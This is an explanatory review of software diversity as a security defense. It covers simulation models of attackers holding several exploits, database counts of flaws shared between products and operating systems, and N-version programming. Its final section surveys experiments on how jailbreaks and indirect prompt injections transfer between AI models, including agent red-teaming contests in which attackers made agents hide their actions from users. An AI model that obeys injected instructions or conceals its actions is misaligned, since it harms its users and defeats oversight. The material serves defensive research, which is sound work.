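In the study's most favorable result, diversifying the applications, software libraries and operating systems together reduced the share of compromised applications by 39%. But the researchers also assumed that the diversified programs had a 0.1 probability of a flaw instead of 0.2. The reduction came from this lower probability and not from the number of variants, because the attacker in this experiment had every exploit, and diversity alone had made almost no difference against such an attacker.

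Lower-quality programs can also leave a diverse network worse off than a uniform one. Against an attacker with every exploit, a network of varied programs with a 0.2 probability of a flaw suffered 1.5 times the damage of a uniform network with a probability of 0.1. This supports critics who thought a company would do better to secure one system well than to manage several badly.

When half the computers in the simulation switched from an operating system with a 0.2 probability of a flaw to one with a 0.4 probability, the share of compromised applications rose from 37% to 45%. The mixed network was still safer than one that used only the worse system, which seems to contradict Schneier's remark that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component. However, the simulated attacker could move to another computer only by exploiting a flaw there. An attacker with a stolen administrator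 login could also use the weaker computers to enter the stronger ones.

Chen and colleagues also scaled every factor from 0 to 1 and estimated how strongly each affected the results. For compromised applications, the coefficient was 0.73 for the attacker's capability and −0.14 for the number of variants. In this model, limiting the exploits available to the attacker mattered far more than adding variants.

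The researchers built a network instead of copying a real one, assumed that its firewalls could not be compromised, and left out defenses that respond to an attack in progress. Their percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any real company, but the reasoning behind the comparisons between attackers with few and many exploits is simple and does not depend on the details of the network.

### Measuring shared flaws

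The calculation for two exploits assumed that every flaw needed its own exploit. Chen and colleagues relaxed this assumption with a measure of correlation. If N variants of a program each have a flaw, and attacking them all takes M different exploits, the correlation is 1 − M/N. For ten flawed variants, the correlation is 0 if they need ten exploits and 0.9, the highest possible value, if one exploit works on all of them.

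The measure correctly gives the total effort an attacker needs, but it does not show how much an attacker can do with a few exploits. The table below shows the share of ten equally common variants that an attacker can enter with the best choice of exploits.

| Flaws in the ten variants | Correlation | One exploit | Two exploits | Five exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate flaw in each | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
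| Five flaws, each in two variants | 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| One flaw in six variants, separate flaws in four | 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| One flaw in all ten | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two middle rows have the same correlation, but a single exploit reaches three times as many computers in one row as in the other. An organization that could not operate with half its computers down would be much safer with five flaws that each affect two variants.

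The paper is inconsistent about how correlation affects damage. In describing its results, it reports that a correlation of 0.5 made no difference against an attacker with every exploit, but could substantially increase the damage from a weaker attacker. In the summary that follows, it concludes that assuming independent flaws does not lead to overestimating how well diversity limits damage. The first account is more plausible, because a shared flaw lets an attacker with few exploits enter more variants.

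*Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (Li, Feng and Hankin, 2018) uses a network of eight computers to show how shared flaws and extra exploits combine to raise the risk to a target. Two products alternate along the network, and an attacker enters at one end with an exploit for one product. If the products share no flaws, the attack stops at the first computer and the risk to the target is zero. If the exploit has a 50% chance of also working on the other product, the risk rises to about 12.5%, the chance of succeeding three times in a row.

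In the last version, some of the computers also run a second service, and the attacker has an exploit for that too. The risk to the target rises to about 50%. A computer usually runs many services, and an administrator may vary one but leave another the same everywhere. An attacker with several exploits can choose the service that varies least.

#### Counting attacks instead of hosts

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, reverse the calculation of reach for AI models. They choose a share of a group of models and look for the smallest number of different attacks that together break that share. They divide this number by the number of models in the group to get "systemic adversarial robustness", which is low when a few attacks are enough to break the chosen share.

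For the ten variants above, this measure differs between the two cases with the same correlation. If each flaw affects two variants, breaking half of the variants takes three exploits, which gives a value of 0.3. If a single flaw affects six variants, it takes only one exploit, which gives 0.1. Breaking all ten takes five exploits in both cases, so the value is 0.5, which equals M/N.

The researchers tested the measure on image classifiers that recognize handwritten digits. Breaking models with different designs and training methods took more separate attacks than breaking models that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then further trained 20 varied models on labels from one "teacher" model. Fewer attacks were now enough to break 85% of the group, but testing each model separately would have missed this change because attacks on individual models succeeded about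 as often as before.

The true value is hard to find because there are too many combinations of attacks to check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. A better search might find a smaller set of attacks, so a group can be more vulnerable than the estimate suggests but not less. Digit classifiers are also much simpler than the models an organization would buy from several providers. There is reason to expect shared flaws among those too, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that seemingly independent models may share vulnerabilities.

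Shared weaknesses can also limit AI systems used for defense. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers AI monitors that all run on the same model, so their errors are correlated. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two is r, the average of N monitors' errors has variance σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N). With a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37% of a single monitor's, but adding more can't reduce it below 30% unless their errors are less correlated.

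### Where to put the variants

An organization with a few software variants can also choose which computers run each one. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, treated this as a map-coloring problem, where each color is a software package and the aim is to give neighboring computers different colors. They tested several methods on a network built from their university's email records, counting two people as neighbors if they wrote to each other.

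Giving neighboring computers different software packages is meant to stop an attacker from spreading between them with a single attack. This approach assumes that the attacker has only one exploit and, as Li and colleagues point out, that different packages share no flaws. In a chain of computers that alternates between packages A and B, a worm with an exploit only for A cannot spread beyond the first computer it infects, but a multi-vector worm with exploits for both can infect the whole chain. If A and B shared a flaw, a worm could do the same with one exploit.

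Careful placement also depends on the worm spreading between neighbors. An email worm may spread this way, since it takes addresses from the computers it infects. But Code Red picked addresses at random and could attack any server on the public Internet directly. Against such a worm, only the share of computers that run each variant matters. If ten variants are equally common and the worm can exploit three, 30% of the computers are vulnerable however the variants are arranged.

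#### Several flaws on each computer

In *Software diversity*, Neti, Somayaji and Locasto ignore the network and model only which computers have which flaws. Each of n computers has k of m possible flaws. If the flaws are evenly spread, an exploit for any one of them reaches nk/m computers. With 1,000 computers, 100 possible flaws and five flaws on each computer, one exploit reaches 50 computers, or 5%.

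An attacker with several exploits does much better, because each computer has five flaws to try. If each computer's flaws are chosen at random, exploits for ten flaws reach about 42% of the computers, and exploits for 20, a fifth of the total, reach about 68%. This population is as diverse as the model allows, which suggests that diversity works poorly when every computer has many flaws. Neti and colleagues concluded that diversity would be an effective defense only if computers' vulnerabilities overlapped far less.

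The paper also uses a simple game to examine whether owners would choose to diversify. Two owners use the same software, and each can pay to switch to the same alternative. If only one switches, they no longer share a flaw, but if both switch, they share one again. Suppose that switching costs half the expected loss from sharing a flaw. If the owners cannot coordinate, the game has an equilibrium in which each keeps the old software with a probability of 75%, so they end up with the same software 62.5% of the time. A company can avoid this problem by choosing the software for all its computers, but no one can do so for the whole Internet.

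### Attackers and defenders that adapt

In the models so far, the attacker's exploits are fixed from the start. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker learn during the outbreak. The chance that an attack on an unfamiliar software package succeeds depends on how vulnerable the package is. After the first success, every later attack on the same package succeeds. Diversity slows the attacker at first, but it protects less as the attacker learns about more packages.

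The defender in this model can remove connections between computers and add safer ones. The researchers report that changing the connections was much more effective than moving software packages around the network. The result is consistent with the Air Force workshop's view that diversity needs to be combined with limits on what one compromised computer can do to the others.

A defender can also change the software during an attack. Chen, Cam and Xu (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, simulated a network modeled on 6,325 users of two social networks. The operating system and the two applications each had ten variants, and each variant had its own flaw. The attacker had exploits for 15 of the 30 flaws. In simulations of 500 time steps, they measured how much longer the attacker took to compromise a third of the computers than in a uniform network.

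| Defender's strategy | Delay in time steps |
|---|---|
| Assign variants once | 10 |
| Replace the software on half the nodes every five steps | 10 |
| Replace software when an attack is detected | 412 |
| Combine regular replacement with detection | 269 |

The large delay depended on a good detector. It missed 10% of compromised programs and raised false alarms for 10% of healthy ones, and the attacker could not disable it. None of the strategies reinstalled the same variant after an attack, so the results do not show how much of the delay came from changing variants and how much from promptly removing the attacker. Regular replacement could do harm by sometimes swapping a variant the attacker could not exploit for one the attacker could.

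The best strategy also depended on the number of exploits. Replacing software after detection kept the damage lowest when the attacker had no more than 12 of the 30 exploits. The combined strategy was best with 13 to 21 exploits, and regular replacement was best with 22 or more. With that many, the attacker could compromise too many computers for the defender to deal with one at a time.

Some later models let the defender work out what the attacker can do. In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), the defender places decoy computers in the network and moves them after each round, as the attackers' movements reveal which exploits they have. The defender soon stopped attackers with few exploits, while those with more lasted one round longer and took more decoys to stop.

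*CyGym* (2025) applied game theory to a simulated network of ten devices with ten exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. The defender did better when there were fewer possible exploits, because it was more likely to know which one the attacker had. This suggests a possible drawback of diversity that simpler models leave out, since each added variant may bring new flaws for the defender to watch for.

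Hossain, Calboreanu and Wilson (2026), in *GTI-mSEMP Framework*, directly model malware that spreads by several vectors through a mixed network. They criticize earlier epidemic models for treating defenses as fixed, and let both attacker and defender adjust their efforts during the outbreak. In their numerical examples, the course of the outbreak changes when one side uses its effort more efficiently. The framework still needs testing against records of real outbreaks.

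Real defenders may find it hard to adapt as quickly as the simulated ones. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives several reasons why few organizations use changing software variants. The variants must change faster than the attacker can adapt, often within seconds, which is too fast for human administrators. Few people have the necessary expertise, and a design made for one network rarely suits another. By Banks's account, NotPetya spread through Maersk in seven minutes, so a defense that relied on staff to choose and install new software would have been too slow.

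The number of variants a defender needs also grows with the attacker's supply of exploits. If a fifth of the variants are flawed, an attacker with two exploits per program can exploit every flawed variant only when there are ten or fewer variants in total. With ten exploits per program, the attacker could do so with up to 50. If AI tools make exploits easier to produce, a number of variants that once left attackers without exploits for some flaws may no longer be enough.

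## Counts and experiments on flaws shared by different software

In the models, the benefit of mixing software depended on how many flaws the variants shared, and the researchers chose that number. Others have tried to measure that number by counting entries in public databases of flaws. Their counts suggest that competing products seldom share a flaw and that operating systems from different families share very few. In an experiment, however, independently written programs failed together more often than expected by chance.

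### Products that do the same job

In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2009), Han, Gao and Deng examined the flaws published in 2007 in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog run by the US government. They were interested in a defense that runs two different products side by side on the same input and treats any difference in behavior as a sign of attack. The defense fails if one input can compromise both products.

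The database had 6,340 valid entries for that year. Han and colleagues focused on the 2,627 about application software, such as browsers, word processors and web servers. Almost all of these products had competitors that could replace them.

| Flaws in application software, 2007 | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries for application software | 2,627 |
| Entries that concern a single product | 2,037 |
| Entries that concern several products | 590 |
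| Distinct flaws behind those 590 entries | 410 |
| Flaws in products that could replace one another | 29 |
| Flaws among the 29 with exploit code available for every product | 20 |
| Flaws among the 20 with the same exploit code for every product | 14 |

One of the 29 flaws was in MagicISO and UltraISO, two competing programs for handling disc images. Both could overflow a buffer when they opened a file containing a very long file name. The database had a separate entry for each program, so the researchers used software to find similar descriptions and then checked the matches by hand. They may have missed shared flaws whose entries were worded differently.

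The 29 flaws account for 69 entries, or 2.6% of those for application software. An organization that ran two competing products would therefore rarely have found the same published flaw in both. But when two products did share a flaw, the attacker usually needed only one exploit. The 70% figure comes from only 20 flaws, and some of the exploits could only crash or hang a program. For example, three small web servers stopped working when they received requests for many nonexistent pages, but a worm could not use that flaw to enter a computer.

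The other 381 flaws found in several products matter more for worms than for the defense Han and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a photo editor and an email program contain the same faulty code for opening images. Nobody would use one in place of the other, so the flaw would not be among the 29. But a worm that exploited it could infect designers' computers through the photo editor and clerks' computers through the email program.

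### One product on several operating systems

An organization can also keep one product and vary the operating system under it. Han and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 2,037 single-product entries and found that 137 involved products that officially ran on more than one operating system. In 116 of those 137 entries (85%), the flaw was present on several systems. Many of the flaws were design errors, which changing the operating system does not fix. For instance, the game Dropteam sent players' names and passwords to its server unencrypted.

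Han and colleagues argued that the attack code would still usually differ. Memory layout can vary between systems. Injected code must also request services from the operating system by number, and the numbers vary even between versions of Windows. This is a good argument about memory attacks, but it does not apply to a design error like Dropteam's, and the study did not count how many exploits actually differed.

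When two products share a flaw but require different attack code, a worm can try a separate exploit on each, and its author needs to find only the one flaw. The difference in code is a bigger obstacle to an attacker facing two products that receive the same input, because a single input has to work on both. Han and colleagues found no real attack with an input that did.

*Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (Coffman and Gearhart, 2019) measured how often an exploit fails when the flaw remains but the compiled code changes. The tests used programs with known flaws from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A compiler produced 100 variants of every program for each of six ways of varying the code, and 100 more with all six combined. The researchers then ran 123 exploits against the variants.

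| Technique | Exploits that take control, stopped | Exploits that read memory, stopped | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective single technique against takeover | 66.0% | 8.0% | About 360% |
| All six techniques combined | 72.6% | 13.2% | About 793% |

Even the strongest combination let through more than a quarter of the exploits that take control, and programs took almost nine times as long to run. It did little against exploits that only read memory. Such an exploit can reveal an administrator's password, which a worm could then use on any variant. Coffman and Gearhart thought their results probably understated the benefit, because a real attack has more stages at which a change in the code could stop it.

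Varying the operating system helps least with the small programs that run websites, such as forums and shopping carts. These accounted for 2,893 of the entries in 2007, more than any other category. Most of them ran on top of a web server and interacted little with the operating system, so Han and colleagues expected the same exploit to work on every operating system.

### Eleven operating systems

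Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011), in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, used the same database to compare 11 server operating systems from the Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD (free systems descended from Berkeley Unix) families. After removing entries that were disputed or too vague, they had 1,887 flaws published between 1994 and September 2010. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, extended the data to the end of 2011, which raised the total to 2,270.

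The researchers read each description and decided whether the flaw was in a driver, the kernel (the core of the operating system), other system software or an application supplied with the system. They counted the flaws shared by each of the 55 possible pairs. They repeated the count without application flaws, and then counted only the remaining flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. The table gives some results from the extended study.

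| Pair | All shared flaws | Without application flaws | Without application or local flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 125 | 40 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 120 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Debian and Windows 2000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

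Using two versions of Windows together gave little protection, because 84% of the 334 flaws recorded for Windows 2008 also affected Windows 2003. Pairs of operating systems from different families shared far fewer flaws.

In the 2011 study, excluding application and local flaws reduced the count of shared flaws by 56% on average. The smaller count suits a server that runs a single service in a locked room. The full count is more useful for office computers, because worms can enter through applications, as Nimda did through Internet Explorer.

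In the extended study's table, nine pairs of systems share no flaws, and 18 share none once application and local flaws are removed, though the paper's text gives 11 and 21. In both counts, the zeros exaggerate how different the systems are, because each of the table's nine pairs includes OpenSolaris, Ubuntu or Windows 2008, the three newest systems, which had fewer years to accumulate flaws. Debian and Windows 2000 are a fairer example of a good pair. They share one flaw, out of 213 recorded for Debian and 495 for Windows 2000.

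Those two systems still had 707 distinct flaws between them, so the author of a multi-vector worm would have had plenty to choose from.

In their 2011 study, Garcia and colleagues also checked whether past counts could help a defender choose systems. They used flaws published up to 2005 to choose four systems with few flaws in common: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Between 2006 and 2010, only one remotely exploitable flaw outside the applications affected more than one of the four, and it affected two. Four machines all running Debian would have shared nine such flaws.

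The few flaws that affected many systems were often in widely used network standards. One flaw in how systems handled TCP, the protocol that manages most Internet connections, affected six systems from the BSD and Windows families. An attacker could use it to make a machine unavailable but not to break in. A 2001 flaw in the remote login service telnet was more useful for a worm, because it let an outsider run commands on Solaris and all three BSD systems.

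### Programs written independently

Two products can fail on the same input even if their programmers never shared any code. This matters for N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run together and the system uses the majority result, so two correct versions can override a third that is faulty. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

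In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each on one million tests. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independent failures would predict. In a passage quoted on Jack Ganssle's embedded software blog, Knight and Leveson reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level for the problem they studied.

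Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misstated what they did. They advised using N-version programming with care and including joint failures in any estimate of its reliability.

The experiment tested accidental errors in programs written for one problem, so its failure rates cannot be applied to attacks on commercial software. It does show that having different people write programs does not guarantee that the programs will fail separately. Garcia and colleagues describe more favorable results for real products. In a study of bug reports for four database servers, only a few bugs affected more than one server, and none caused more than two to fail.

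N-version programming was long used mainly in safety-critical systems, because five versions cost roughly five times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. Models trained on much of the same public code might still make the same mistakes. Repeating Knight and Leveson's test on programs from different models could check this.

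### From joint failures to attacks

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied this research to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct", but that systems with several versions had been much more reliable on average than single versions. In their view, a defender needs to know both how good each system is and how strongly the systems' failures depend on one another.

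They expressed this dependence with a formula. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that system A fails against a particular attack x, and let Q_A be the average of that chance over all attacks, weighted by how often each occurs. With the same definitions for system B,

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the attacks that tend to defeat A also tend to defeat B, and negative if A is strong where B is weak. Chen and colleagues' correlation measure counts the exploits an attacker needs, whereas this formula gives the chance that a single attack defeats both systems.

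Littlewood and Strigini used two intrusion detectors as their example, but the formula also works for two web servers. Suppose that 10% of attacks target a feature that is hard to program correctly, and that on any particular attack the two servers fail independently of each other.

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Chance of entering A | Chance of entering B | Chance of entering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
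| Against the difficult feature | 10% | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All others | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Average | | 10% | 10% | 3.25% |

If the two servers' failures were independent overall, an attack would enter both 1% of the time. The actual rate is more than three times as high because both teams struggled with the same feature. A second server is still useful, since only about a third of the attacks that enter one server also enter the other.

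The average is too optimistic if attackers can choose which attacks to use. An attacker who knew about the difficult feature would use only attacks of the first type, and about 30% of those would enter both servers. This is a weakness in applying results from accidental failures to security. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that attackers control the mix of attacks, and recommended measuring defenses separately against each type.

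They also distinguished between keeping development teams apart and making them work differently. Separate teams can still misunderstand the same difficult requirement. Requiring different methods may reduce that risk, and a defender who knows each product's weaknesses can choose two products that fail against different attacks. In principle, the chance that both fail can then be lower than if their failures were independent, or even zero.

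How much protection multiple systems add also depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini used the example of the 13 root servers that help computers find Internet addresses. If an attacker has to guess a different, well-chosen password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If all 13 have the same software defect, the extra work is minimal. And if any captured server can corrupt the others, the attacker needs to break into only one. Running different software on the servers would help mainly against the shared defect.

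### What vulnerability databases leave out

A vulnerability database contains only flaws that someone has found and reported, so counts from it cannot show whether undisclosed flaws are shared as rarely as published ones. Garcia and colleagues were especially concerned about undisclosed flaws, because an organization that installs every patch is still exposed to them. They cite an analysis of Fedora Linux and the bug-tracking program Bugzilla in which attackers had exploited 34% of the flaws before disclosure.

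Popular products are also searched more closely for flaws. If few people look for flaws in a less common operating system, it will seem to share few with Windows even if it shares many. Software makers may fix some flaws without reporting them to the database. Garcia and colleagues therefore described their results as promising rather than definitive.

The list of affected products can be wrong in either direction. A reporter may name two systems without testing both, which makes shared flaws look more common than they are, or may omit other systems that have the flaw. For example, the 2011 study counted nine systems affected by the TCP flaw, while the 2013 extension listed six. Red Hat was not among the six, although some of its releases were affected, according to its website.

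Shared libraries and other common components are easy to miss for the same reason. If several products include the same library, a database may record a flaw under the library's name without listing every product that contains it. Garcia and colleagues found a similar case in BIND, a program that looks up Internet names. The database listed five operating systems as affected by one BIND flaw, but it linked to notices from three BSD systems that were apparently also vulnerable if they ran BIND.

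Inconsistent listing may also explain why two studies disagree about Linux. Han and colleagues found that 64% of the Linux flaws published in 2007 affected several versions of Linux, which they attributed to the shared kernel. Garcia and colleagues found fewer shared flaws than they expected and thought this was because each version customizes its kernel and system software. Both explanations may be partly right, but Garcia and colleagues' count would be too low if the database recorded some flaws under the kernel's name and not under every version that used it.

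Some errors make diversity look less useful than it is. The operating system counts combine all releases of each system, but two particular releases may never have had the same flaw at the same time. When Garcia and colleagues compared three releases of Debian with three of Red Hat, only two of the nine pairs shared any flaws, and those two shared one each. The database also does not include working exploits, so some shared flaws may have needed a separate exploit for each system.

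The database also omits weak passwords and misplaced trust, because it defines a vulnerability as "a mistake in software". It therefore has no entry for an administrator who chooses "admin123" or uses one login for every server.

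## Experiments on attacks that transfer between AI models

Shared flaws are harder to count in AI models than in operating systems, because a model's weakness is rarely a single mistake that someone can find, list and repair. Researchers therefore test for shared flaws by making an attack on one model and trying it on others.

Most of these tests use one of two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its makers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection puts the attacker's instructions into a model's input, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The injection is indirect if the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email. Indirect injections are especially dangerous with AI agents, models that can use tools, because an agent may act on the hidden instructions by sending a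 file or making a payment.

### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers develop an attack on one model, the source, and then try it on other models, the targets. They usually keep only the attacks that worked on the source and send them unchanged to the targets. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides which attempts succeeded. The transfer rate is the share of attempts on the targets that succeeded.

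A transfer rate means little without a comparison. Suppose 30% of the attacks made on model A also work on model B. If attacks made directly on B succeed 35% of the time, the two models have much the same weaknesses, and an attacker who can practice only on A loses little. If direct attacks succeed 95% of the time, attacks made on A miss most of B's weaknesses. Researchers also need to know how often B would have complied with the same request without any attack.

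A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that worked once may fail on the same model the next time. If only half of the attacks developed on model A still work when researchers rerun them on A, a 45% transfer rate to model B is nearly as high as one could expect.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that weaker judges often count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful, which makes transfer look more common than it is. They collected ten answers to every prompt and used a stricter judge to score each answer from 0 to 1. An attack's strength is its average score, and its success is its highest score. For example, an attack that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9.

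### Early results with text and images

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration that attacks can transfer between chatbots. They used an automated search to find strings of text that made small open models answer harmful requests when added to them. They then tried the strings on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

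| Target | Request alone | One string | Three strings joined | At least one attempt worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The second column of percentages is the best measure of transfer because it shows the results of a single attack, while the last column allows the attacker several different attempts. PaLM-2's results are also slightly inflated, because the researchers checked eight of its answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

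For comparison, a string made directly for Vicuna, one of the open source models, worked on 98% of new requests. Transferred strings worked much less often on the commercial models but, except on Claude 2, still far more often than the request alone. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, apparently because the string became too closely fitted to the models used to make it.

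A year later, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reported almost no transfer in tests of more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. The researchers adjusted an image until it made a model answer harmful requests. This always worked on the model they were attacking, but the image had little or no effect on any other model, even one that used the same language model or the same image-processing component. Images adjusted to work on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

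The exceptions were nearly identical models. When models had the same starting point and differed only in some additional training data, the share of harmful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image made using eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack in most cases. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that they had not shown transferable image attacks to be impossible, because they had tested only one family of methods and somebody might find a better one.

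### Why an attack works on two models

Both early studies suggest that attacks transfer between similar models, but neither shows which kind of similarity matters. Researchers have proposed several answers, which overlap because models with similar training tend to process text in similar ways.

#### Similar internal representations

A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it answers. Angell and colleagues proposed that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in this representation, so that two models with similar representations should fall to the same jailbreaks. To compare models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts each model placed closest to each one. If G_A and G_B are the sets of prompt-and-neighbor pairs for models A and B, then

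similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

where ∩ stands for the pairs that appear in both sets. The value is 1 if the models agree on every neighbor and 0 if they agree on none. Only harmless prompts go into the measure, so two models cannot score as similar just because both refuse the same requests.

The researchers ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, which gave 380 pairs of source and target models. They checked how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Among very similar models, the prediction was never poor. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so similarity of this kind makes transfer likely, but transfer can also occur without it.

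This correlation could have another cause, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. They trained one model, the student, to imitate another company's model, the teacher, using the teacher's answers to harmless requests. In the clearest case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbors, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred better to the teacher, although the student's training included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. The same happened with two other pairs of models. This is the best evidence that similar representations cause transfer, though it comes from only three pairs.

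#### A shared base model

Companies often build products by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models fine-tuned from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The researchers could predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version they had not used before, using only the original model's representations.

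Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of a shared base model from the effect of shared training data. They started with 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text in separate runs with different random starting values. The researchers made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They sent each of these models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and compared how often each prompt worked.

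| What two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | Prompts that reliably break one and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, training text and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Training text and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a base model made two models fail on almost the same prompts. When the base models differed, sharing the training text had little effect on which prompts succeeded. The training text accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed.

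The study's correlation of 0.779 is high for models trained separately on different text. But the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs trained on the same text, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a base model. An attacker who practices on a similar model can therefore expect to find prompts that work on the target, but not necessarily the ones that work best.

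The models in the study had at most a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than commercial systems have. They also had the same basic design and nearly always the same safety data. Models from competing companies differ in all these respects, so their weaknesses may overlap less than the last row suggests. The judge missed many refusals, but the pattern was the same when two of the researchers labeled answers from four of the models by hand.

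For an organization that buys AI models from several companies, whether the models share a base model may matter more than which companies sell them. Using two providers that fine-tuned the same open model offers little protection against transfer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It cites research on programming tasks in which combining different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. That research measured accidental errors rather than attacks, but it is the AI counterpart of Knight and Leveson's result. Training models to imitate another model can create the same problem between companies that share no base model, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues showed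 with digit classifiers trained on one teacher's labels.

#### A shared format

Some attacks transfer because different models read their input in a similar format. The format marks whether words come from the user, the model itself or a tool, and an attacker can try to imitate those marks. In a test reported in *CounterSteer* (2026), researchers replayed attacks that people had made on other models against OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Attacks that forged the format succeeded 10% to 30% of the time and accounted for at least 90% of successes on both models. Attacks that mainly disguised their wording to get past a detector succeeded about 0.4% of the time.

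The two models come from different companies, yet far more attacks worked on both than chance would predict. This resembles the problem the Air Force workshop warned about, that a common standard is a kind of monoculture. If models need some way of marking who is speaking, attacks that exploit the marking may still work after one model is replaced with another.

### Large public competitions

Laboratory studies mostly use open models, because researchers can examine their internals. Public competitions provide better evidence about commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules. The contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, such as a shopping assistant or an agent with access to medical records. More than 60,000 attempts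 succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario at least once. Indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organizers took the attacks that had succeeded on each model and tried them on the others. Attacks generally did best on the model they were made for, but many transferred. Those that had worked on the more resistant models succeeded on the widest range of targets. Models from the same company tended to have similar weaknesses. One attack template, for example, succeeded in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three Google models, and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. The template evidently exploited a weakness common to all five.

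A second competition, in late 2025, used only indirect injections and required attackers to make the agent hide its actions from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

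| Model on which participants made the attack | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
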